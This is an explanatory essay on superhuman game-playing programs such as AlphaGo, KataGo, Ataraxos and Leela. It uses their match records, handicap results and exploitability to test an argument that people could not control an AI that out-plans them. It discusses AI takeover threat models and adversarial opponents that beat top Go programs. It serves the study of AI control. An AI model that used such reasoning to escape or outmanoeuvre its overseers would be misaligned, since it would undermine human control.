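# What superhuman game-playing AI shows about strategic superiority and its limits

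## The question, and how game-playing programs work

Computer programs play chess, Go and several other strategy games better than any human. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Lee had won 18 world titles, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. A successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of training.

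A program is superhuman at a game if it reliably beats the best human players under stated conditions. This standard covers only ordinary games, so a program can meet it and still have a weakness that the right opponent could find.

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, explains why chess and Go programs worry people more than pocket calculators do, though both outdo every human at their task. The programs need no human partner, and even their makers do not fully understand how they work. Their training also rewards a long-term goal, so a chess program may give up its queen now for a win much later.

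### The argument

The worry that machines will take control predates superhuman game-playing programs. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind that forecast. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. A version of this argument based on games runs as follows.

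1. AI already out-plans the best humans in games.
2. A better planner wins by moves that its opponents do not foresee.
3. So people could not control an AI that plans better than they do in general.

Premise 1 can be checked against each program's record. Premise 2 is more of a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain it using the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion site to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that predicting Stockfish's moves requires playing as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win.

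*Vingean uncertainty* supports the same premise with a thought experiment. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Your predictions for the two players' next moves are identical, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one you missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The essay makes an exception for very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where perfect play is common knowledge, so no program can surprise anyone by playing better.

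Besides these two premises, the conclusion assumes that an advantage on the board carries over to a world without fixed rules or equal starting positions. Yudkowsky (2015) acknowledges this gap in *Cognitive uncontainability*, where he notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Barak and Edelman go further, arguing that an AI with long-term plans would face people with AI tools of their own, and that real events are chaotic enough to make elaborate plans lose much of their value. Russell's own account requires objectives that people have specified badly, as well as superior planning.

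A planner can dominate people without being perfect, so the argument does not need to assume perfection. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes this point about a chess program that misjudges certain positions and still beats every human. Whether people can exploit such flaws is a separate question that needs a different kind of test.

| Test | Bears on | Reason |
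|---|---|---|
| Is the program superhuman, and by how much? | Premise 1 | Some famous wins came under conditions that favoured one side |
| How large a head start offsets its skill? | Conclusion | People might enter a real contest with most of the resources |
| Can opponents foresee its moves? | Premise 2 | The premise predicts that they cannot |
| What did its wins come from? | Premises 1 and 2 | Speed or precise execution can win games without better planning |
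| Does it deceive? | Premise 2 | A lie can hide a move as well as deep calculation can |
| Can a trained opponent beat it? | Premise 1 and conclusion | A planner that beats champions may still lose to a peculiar strategy |
| Does a repair hold? | Conclusion | A weakness that survives repair leaves opponents a way to win |
| Does the result carry over outside the game? | The step from premises to conclusion | Games fix the rules, the goal and the available moves |

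*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* shows how one program can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. The essay accepts that AlphaZero reliably crushes grandmasters in a fair fight, but argues that experts can understand most of its moves and that it is superior only in even contests.

### Kinds of games

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. They are also games of open information, in which both players see the whole position. In such a game every position *s* has a true value, *v\**(*s*), which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. A computer could in principle find this value by working backwards from finished games, but chess and Go have too many possible move sequences to search in full. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver,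 Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of sequences at roughly *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of a game. This is about 10<sup>123</sup> for chess (35 moves, 80 turns) and about 10<sup>360</sup> for Go (250 moves, 150 turns).

Other games have hidden information, which one player knows and another does not. Stratego players cannot see the rank of an opponent's pieces, and poker players cannot see each other's cards. The best move then depends on what the opponent holds and on what the opponent will infer from the move. If a player always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones, opponents soon learn to infer the cards from the bets. Russell credits the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort with recognizing that a rational player may have to act at random to avoid being second-guessed.

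With three or more players, the zero-sum logic no longer applies, because another player's loss is not automatically your gain. If three people divide a prize by majority vote, any two can shut out the third, who cannot guarantee a share however well they reason. Success depends on alliances, as it does in Diplomacy, the seven-player negotiation game that Meta's program Cicero plays. Skill at chess is therefore weak evidence of skill at games that require winning people over.

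### From a position to a move

Most programs for chess and Go combine a search that looks ahead with an evaluation that scores the positions it reaches. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Turing and also identifies it in Deep Blue. Programs can differ greatly in how much they rely on each part. In the 2017 matches between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish scored positions with hand-written rules and examined 70 million per second. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand per second and used a neural network to choose which ones to examine.

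AlphaGo used separate networks for two jobs. Its policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being played. Silver and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time (the best earlier result was 44.4%). It then trained further by playing earlier versions of itself. After that, the policy network could win 85% of its games without looking ahead, playing against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

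The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes and gave poor estimates for new positions. They then trained it on 30 million positions instead, each from a different game the program had played against itself, which largely fixed the problem. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one with two outputs (Google DeepMind, 2017), and AlphaZero kept that arrangement.

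Go programs look ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. A visit starts from the position on the board and follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position outside the tree. The program adds that position to the tree and runs the networks on it to get a probability for each next move and a value for the position. It then uses that value to update the average for every move on the path, changing the value's sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. After the last visit, the program plays the move it has visited most.

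The rule for choosing which move to follow is the core of the method. Each move gets a score with two parts: the average value of the visits so far, plus a bonus. The bonus is large for a move that the policy network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the visits to that move add up. The program follows the move with the highest total:

$$a = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}} \left[\, Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

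Here *Q* is the average value of move *a* in position *s*, *P* is the probability the policy network gives that move, *N* is the number of visits to a move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. In AlphaZero, *c* rises slowly during the search, but the average values still eventually outweigh the network's initial probabilities, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains.

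A small example shows search overturning the network's first preference. Take a position with three legal moves, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.6 (A), 0.3 (B) and 0.1 (C). Let *c* be 1, let values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and give an unvisited move an average of 0. (Programs differ on this last detail. The one in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) treats unvisited moves as losses.)

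Before any visits, all three scores are zero, and the tie goes to A because it is the most likely move. The position after A looks decent, with a value of +0.2. The second visit also follows A, but goes one move deeper and reaches a strong reply by the opponent, with a value of −0.4. This lowers A's average to −0.1. A's score is now −0.1 + 0.6 × √2 ÷ 3, or 0.18, while B's score is 0 + 0.3 × √2 ÷ 1, or 0.42. The third visit therefore follows B. It returns +0.3, as do all later visits to B.

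| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.28 | A | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | B | +0.3 |

Visits 5 to 8 all go to B. By the ninth visit, the bonus for A has grown enough that the program tries A again, with a poor result. After ten visits, B has seven, A has three and C has none, so the program plays B, even though its policy network gave B half the probability it gave A.

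Search improves on the policy network only while the value network's estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states. If the value network had wrongly scored the positions after A at +0.3, ten visits would have reinforced the mistake. More visits help when they reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, but they help much less when the error persists down every line the program examines.

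### Self-play

AlphaZero learned both outputs of its network through self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. In each game tree search picks the moves for both sides. The program records how the search divided its visits among the moves (π) and who won (*z*, which is +1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

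$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a value estimate *v* that differs from the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities **p** towards the share of visits the search gave each move, so that the network learns to propose immediately the moves that the search needed many visits to find. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small (its *c* is a different constant from the one in the search rule). The improved network makes the search better, the better search produces better games, and those games train the next network. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network 700,000 times in this way, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. After eight hours AlphaZero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

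*Minibal* (2026) still describes this recipe as a dominant template for superhuman play in games of perfect information. KataGo follows it too, with extra features that reduce the computation needed for training. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) studied it.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

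Self-play rewards a program for beating itself. We can use game theory to study whether that also makes it safe against every other opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain the terms, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

A player who always throws rock beats one who always throws scissors and loses to one who always throws paper. Always throwing paper is the *best response* to always throwing rock, meaning the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. The three players also show *non-transitivity*, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. They therefore can't be ranked from best to worst, and a rating that gives each player a single number will wrongly predict the result of at least one of the three matches.

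An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, throwing each option a third of the time. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a player who does this averages zero against any opponent. A player's *exploitability* is how much more a best response gains against that player than it would against perfect play. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1. One who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

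A strategy that is hard to exploit does not necessarily win. The perfectly random player only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always throws rock. More importantly for premise 1, a program can beat every human it meets and still be highly exploitable, provided that none of them plays the best response to it. The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. In the three-way vote over a prize, two players can still combine against someone who plays an equilibrium strategy.

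Idealised self-play leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that go back to George Brown's work in 1951. In Brown's procedure, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the *whole record* of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if both records are mostly rock, both players switch to paper. As paper accumulates, scissors becomes the better reply, and later rock again. Each new throw changes the proportions less as the record grows, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors each approach a third.

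The record of earlier versions is essential because a player can learn to beat its latest version every time without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a version that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock. If each new version learns only to beat the one before it, the player is back where it started after three rounds.

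Real training departs from the ideal in several ways. A network moves a small step towards better play instead of computing an exact best response, and it stops after a finite number of steps. It also learns from the positions reached in its own games. If neither copy ever plays a strange strategy, nothing in the training data corrects the network's evaluation of the positions that strategy would produce. The choice of training opponents also matters. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network against randomly selected earlier versions of itself to stop it adapting too closely to the current one. AlphaZero trains only against its latest version, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can cause that kind of overfitting.

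Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. There had been some reason to expect top Go programs to be safe from such opponents. Self-play tends to expose easy exploits, and the program learns to avoid them. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that strong players can be ranked consistently even if beginners cannot.

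Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly, because the game has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent against one fixed program and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower limit on the program's exploitability. If the opponent wins nothing, the program may have no weakness, or the search may have been too short to find one.

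## Establishing that a program is superhuman

Premise 1 is that AI already out-plans the best humans in games, and the evidence for it is mostly match results. A match is a small sample of games, so a lopsided score over five games may be luck. The opponent's strength also matters, because the comparison is with the best human players. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online Diplomacy league and that its creator still presented it as a human-level player.

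The conditions of play can favour either side. A short time limit helps a program that needs only a second per move. A human who has never seen the program play cannot prepare for it, but one who studies its games for weeks may find a pattern to exploit. If the program also learns during the match, that pattern may disappear before the human can exploit it twice. The most demanding test of a program is therefore a long series in which the human can study its games and adapt, but the program is not allowed to learn.

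### From a score to an Elo gap

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, turns a difference in strength into an expected score. If one player is *d* points ahead of another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players can each expect 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten wins for every loss. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that a score *s* implies:

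$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 80% implies a gap of about 240 points whether the players met five times or a hundred, but the estimate is more reliable after a longer match. The table below shows an 80% score over matches of different lengths. The third column is the chance that a player of exactly equal strength would do at least as well. The last column is the smallest gap at which such a score would still have a 5% chance of occurring, and a negative number means that the winner could be the weaker player.

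| Games | Wins–losses | Chance for an equal player | Smallest gap with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–1 | 19% | −115 |
| 10 | 8–2 | 5.5% | −5 |
| 20 | 16–4 | 0.6% | +70 |
| 100 | 80–20 | less than one in a billion | +165 |

These figures assume that the games are independent and that neither player's strength changes. Real matches don't fully meet either assumption, because people tire, get discouraged or learn.

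### AlphaGo against professionals

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, but a player facing an equal opponent would win at least four of five games 19% of the time (in six of the 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses). The score suggests that AlphaGo was about 240 Elo points stronger than Lee, but it does not rule out that AlphaGo was 100 points weaker.

The match was better evidence in other respects. Lee was one of the strongest players in the world, and he had money at stake. He received $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 for the game he won, and he would have received $1 million for winning the match. But all five games took place within a week, which gave him little time to study the program.

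An earlier result is statistically stronger, but the opponent was weaker. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to nil, according to Google DeepMind. A player equal to Fan would win all five games only 3% of the time. But the best players were much stronger than Fan, so the result showed only that AlphaGo could beat a professional.

A later version of the program, known as Master, settled the matter by winning 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around New Year 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that it beat Ke Jie, the reigning world champion. A player only as strong as its opponents would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of winning all 60 games. The formula gives no finite rating gap for a perfect score, but a player less than about 515 points stronger than its opponents would have less than a 5% chance of such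 a run.

The online games were unofficial, and professionals may not try as hard in them as they would in a formal match. In May 2017 Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, lost all three games of a match against Master in Wuzhen, China. This confirmed the online results under match conditions, though three wins alone would be weak evidence, since an equal player wins three in a row one time in eight. Ke lost the first game by only half a point, but that does not mean he nearly won, because AlphaGo's value network ignores the margin of victory and rates a safe win by half a point as highly as a win by twenty.

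Go programs were therefore superhuman by 2017. It is less certain that the version Lee faced was superhuman, because Master was much stronger. In a chart from Google DeepMind, the version that played Lee has a rating of about 3,700 and Master has one of about 4,800. That gap of 1,100 points gives the older version an expected score of about 0.2% against Master. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero also beat the older version by 100 games to 0. But those games were between two related programs, and because of non-transitivity, the result cannot simply be added to the older version's lead over Lee to predict how AlphaGo Zero would do against people.

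### Ataraxos and the design of a fair test

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces, and each piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. Players usually win by capturing the opponent's Flag. Two programs have achieved nearly identical scores against human Stratego players, but one score is much better evidence of superhuman play than the other.

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022, a score of 84%. Google DeepMind (2022) described this as an all-time top-three ranking among the site's human experts. In July 2025 Ataraxos, a program from researchers at four American universities, scored 85% against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Under the Elo formula, these scores correspond to a rating gap of about 290 points for DeepNash and about 300 for Ataraxos.

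*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos and explains why DeepNash's score overstated its strength. Most players had left Gravon by 2022, and the site's final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of programs. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed and that they could therefore safely exploit the same weakness repeatedly.

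Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, so they have an interest in this criticism, but later results support it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer. The researchers asked DeepMind for a direct match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

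The Ataraxos test avoids each of these problems. Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national championships, and has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. He played 20 games over three weeks, a schedule meant to prevent fatigue and give him time to prepare. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so a trick that worked once was likely to work again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. The researchers have published all 20 games, so other players can check for weaknesses that Niemeijer missed.

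The researchers paid Niemeijer $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He earned $1,300 in total and would have earned $3,000 if he had won every game. These are modest sums, though he also had his reputation to defend. The time limit probably favoured the program. Each player had 15 minutes per game, plus three free seconds for every move, while Ataraxos needed only about 1.26 seconds per move.

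Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Counting each draw as half a win gives 17 points out of 20, which is the 85% score. The researchers also report a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this good if neither player were stronger. This calculation ignores the draws and leaves 15 wins in 16 decisive games. Between equal players, all 2<sup>16</sup> sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. Sixteen of them contain exactly one loss for Ataraxos and one contains none, so

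$$p = \frac{16 + 1}{2^{16}} = \frac{17}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00026$$

Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were far from independent, partly because Niemeijer adapted during the series. The p-value is therefore only what the test would give if they were independent. Learning should have helped Niemeijer, which makes the score more impressive, but early defeats could also have discouraged him or led him to try risky experiments. Even so, discouragement or risky play would need to have had a very large effect to turn an even contest into 15 wins and one loss.

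After the series, the researchers took Ataraxos to the 2025 world championship (1 to 3 August), where anyone attending could play it. It won 38 of 40 games. These games covered a wider range of playing styles than the series, but each opponent had less time to study the program, and not all of them would have been top players.

Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" as a measure of skill in Stratego. Good players have to take risks and vary their play at random, so the better player loses more often than in chess. A 300-point gap may therefore reflect a greater difference in skill than the same gap in chess.

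The effect of luck is clearer in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces a side. A version of the program that did not look ahead beat Niemeijer, who is also the top-ranked Barrage player, by 26 wins to 21 with three draws. An equal player would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games 28% of the time, so those 50 games did not establish which side was better. The full program then won a second series by 31 to 14 with five draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent. An equal player would do that well less than 1% of the time.

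### How Ataraxos looks ahead

Ataraxos cannot search from the actual position as a Go program does, because the identities of most of its opponent's pieces are hidden. It handles this with a *belief network*, trained on self-play games to predict those identities from how the pieces have moved and fought.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, with more likely arrangements coming up more often. It tries each candidate move in these imagined positions and uses its policy network to play both sides for up to 40 moves, counting each player's moves separately. It then averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, lowers the others, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities, so that its moves reveal less.

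The imagined games assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so the program limits how far the search can shift its probabilities from those of the policy network. Without that limit, the program's rating in a test fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it reached with no search. The unrestricted search had found moves that worked against quirks of its own network but failed against other opponents.

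### A longer record in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand their armies across a map and try to capture the enemy's general. They can see only their own territory and the squares next to it. Both players move at the same time, once every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a test in which an unchanged program played on the game's public two-player ladder for two months, from April to June 2026. The program won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the test.

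The program beat Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated human players, by 189 games to 67. The game's community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever. The score implies a rating gap of about 180 points, and an equally strong player would have less than a one in 10<sup>14</sup> chance of doing as well. Mithraaaa also had 256 games to notice a weakness, far more than Niemeijer had. But these were ordinary ladder games, with no payment for winning and no three-week schedule for preparation, so it is unclear how hard Mithraaaa looked for one.

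The evidence from the games against shimatetsu is weaker. The program won 32–18, which implies a rating gap of about 100 points, and Straka and colleagues report a p-value of 0.032. But when the two-month test ended, the score was only 25–17, and an equal player would do at least that well 14% of the time. The researchers kept counting until 20 September, which added seven wins and one loss. Being able to choose when to stop counting raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck, so 0.032 overstates the evidence.

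The weekly standings favor a program that plays constantly, because the site lowers a player's displayed rating when their skill is uncertain, and this uncertainty shrinks as they play more games. To check the ranking, Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ladder games. Their program came first in all six versions of the calculation and led by 137 to 156 points in the three that used Elo.

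They also estimated the probability that another player deserved a rating at least as high. In the Elo versions, this ranged from 0.3% to 25%, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to recent games. The ladder results are good evidence that the program was the best player over the whole period, but weaker evidence that it was the best at every point. Because turns lasted half a second, it is also unclear how much of the program's advantage came from speed.

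### Average results and the worst case

All these scores are averages over the strategies that opponents happened to choose, so none of them measures exploitability. Master's 60 straight wins don't show how it would have played in the kinds of position that never came up. Niemeijer came closest to deliberately searching for a best response in his three weeks, but he had only 20 games to find one, whereas an opponent trained for that purpose can lose as many games as it needs to while it learns.

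## Measuring how large a head start offsets superior skill

Go programs beat professionals so reliably in even games that a score such as Master's 60 wins out of 60 doesn't show how large the gap in skill is. Players can measure the gap in stones in Go, or pieces in chess, by giving the weaker side a head start and increasing it until each side wins half the games. This measurement also matters to the argument about controlling AI, because people might hold most of the resources when a real contest with an AI begins.

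### What two stones are worth

In an even game of Go, Black moves first and White receives *komi*, 6.5 points under Japanese rules, to compensate for moving second. In *Table*, a web page on handicap values, antti (2020) uses komi to calculate what a move is worth. If Black passed on the first turn, the players would have swapped roles, and White would have to give up the 6.5 points and grant Black another 6.5 to make the game fair again. One move is therefore worth about 13 points. In a two-stone game, Black has one extra move and White gets no komi, so Black is about 19.5 points ahead.

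KataGo can estimate the margin of victory in points, so antti also used it to estimate what the handicaps are worth. Its direct estimates were 17.9 points for two stones and 72.4 for six. When antti instead searched for the komi at which KataGo rated the game as even, the results were 21.5 and 79.5 points. Estimates for large handicaps are therefore only rough.

### The match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

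Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, in a match marking ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, which the broadcast valued at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose this handicap because he thought that humans could not win an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite.

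The time limits favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each further move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, or about 48 minutes in total in the longest game. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had a strong incentive to win, since he received 50 million won (about $34,000) for each game and another 50 million for each win. He had also spent months studying the program, The Korea Times reported.

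Shin has an 18.5-point head start, so he wins if his moves lose fewer than 18.5 points in total relative to KataGo's. The table shows how much of the head start he lost.

| Game | Result | Moves by both players | Points Shin lost from his lead | Average loss per move by Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shin resigned when 28.8 points behind | 245 | 47 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 | 0.10 |
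| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 | 0.06 |

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move in game 1 upset the plan. The program approached his corner stone from three spaces away, whereas people usually play closer or extend along the side. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless.

Shin still led well into the middle game. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* reports that his estimated chance of winning slipped little by little, and then a small mistake around move 90 made the game nearly even. Shin sensed the change and tried around move 102 to surround a large White group in the centre, a big risk that suited the stronger player. The group escaped and KataGo took the lead. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right, and Shin resigned with nearly two hours left on his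 clock.

Before game 2, Shin had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones, even in practice, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. When KataGo invaded the lower-right corner in that game, he steered play into a long *joseki*, a standard sequence of moves that professionals memorize. The players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board. Around 25 of Shin's moves therefore came from memory, in a sequence that professionals had studied with AI for years, so KataGo had little chance to gain on him there. It also had less of the board left to catch up on.

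Later in the game, Shin broke his own rule against fighting. He could have connected his stones safely in the centre, but instead he cut a large White group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he checked the clock first and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% during the fight, but he kept the lead.

In game 3, Shin played quietly from the start. The commentator Park Jung-sang, in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, noted that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to reduce complications. No large fight followed. The Korea Times reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

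### What a 99% estimate means for the weaker player

Shin started each of the three games with an estimated 99% chance of winning and lost one. The estimate came from KataGo, which learned to evaluate positions through self-play, so it is roughly the chance that KataGo would win from Shin's position against another copy of itself. Shin's own chance also depends on how many points he loses per move, which the estimate does not include, so his loss does not show that the estimate was wrong.

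The Elo formula shows how much difference this could make. A 99% score corresponds to a lead of about 800 points. Suppose we can subtract the difference in skill from that lead. If KataGo were 600 points stronger than Shin, two stones would leave him 200 points ahead, and he would win 76% of the time, compared with only 24% if KataGo were 1,000 points stronger. The screen would show 99% before the game in both cases. The real relationship is less simple, because a stronger player gets more out of an extra stone.

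A 99% estimate can also be much safer late in a game than early on. Early in game 1, Shin still had more than a hundred moves to make, many of them in complicated positions. Late in game 3, he had settled most of his territory and had few chances left to make a serious mistake.

### How much three games establish

Shin's result does not show that two stones made him the favourite, because an evenly matched player wins at least two games out of three half the time. The result is compatible with almost any chance of winning each game between 14% and 98%. At 14%, he would have had about a 5% chance of winning at least two games, and at 98%, he would have had about a 6% chance of losing at least one. This calculation assumes that his chances were the same in each game, although he changed his approach after the first.

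Shin told reporters that he "still can't say with confidence" that he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, and he was reluctant to discuss the right handicap for a rematch.

The match counts against some of the earlier guesses. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts thought a human might need six stones. They had some reason for pessimism, since KataGo had dominated professionals who took two stones and had often won when giving three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. But six stones are worth about four times as many points as two, so if Shin had needed six for an even contest, he would have been very unlikely to win twice with two. We cannot tell from the result whether he needs one, two or three, and a professional with less preparation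 or less time might need more.

Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The IBTimes article does explain the two-stone handicap and quotes Shin's view that it is "currently impossible" to win an even game. But a reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that the best human had caught up with Go programs.

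### Chess programs that start without a piece

Chess provides a much larger record. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. By December 2025, special versions of it that start the game a piece down had played more than a million games on the website Lichess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers and provided most of the published scores. He has an interest in the project's success, but the opponents include some of the best players in the world.

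The table lists some of the results. The knight-odds scores come from two forum discussions that Kaufman started, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). The other scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A time limit of "3 min + 2 s" gives a player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

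| Leela gives up | Opponent | Games | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 16 | 3 min + 2 s | 87.5% |
| Knight | Anonymous grandmaster | 9 | 15 min + 5 s | 50% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 59 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem field, average rating 2166 | 31 | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 3 min + 1 s | 41% |

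In chess between strong players, an extra knight is usually enough to win. Yet before Nakamura's 16 games, players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games, with no wins, against the same version of Leela when it started without a knight. Leela's superiority in fast chess is clearly not limited to even contests, although *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero's is.

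Strong players, at least, do better with more time. The anonymous grandmaster in the table scored evenly with 15 minutes per game, and Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would do the same with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Even an extra second per move can help. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games, most of them against strong titled players with three minutes each. Kaufman then added a second per move, which gives a player more than a minute extra in a 70-move game. Leela's results fell by over 100 rating points, though practice may explain part of the drop, because most of the slower games came after the players had tried the faster ones. Xiong was still the only player to finish with a winning score.

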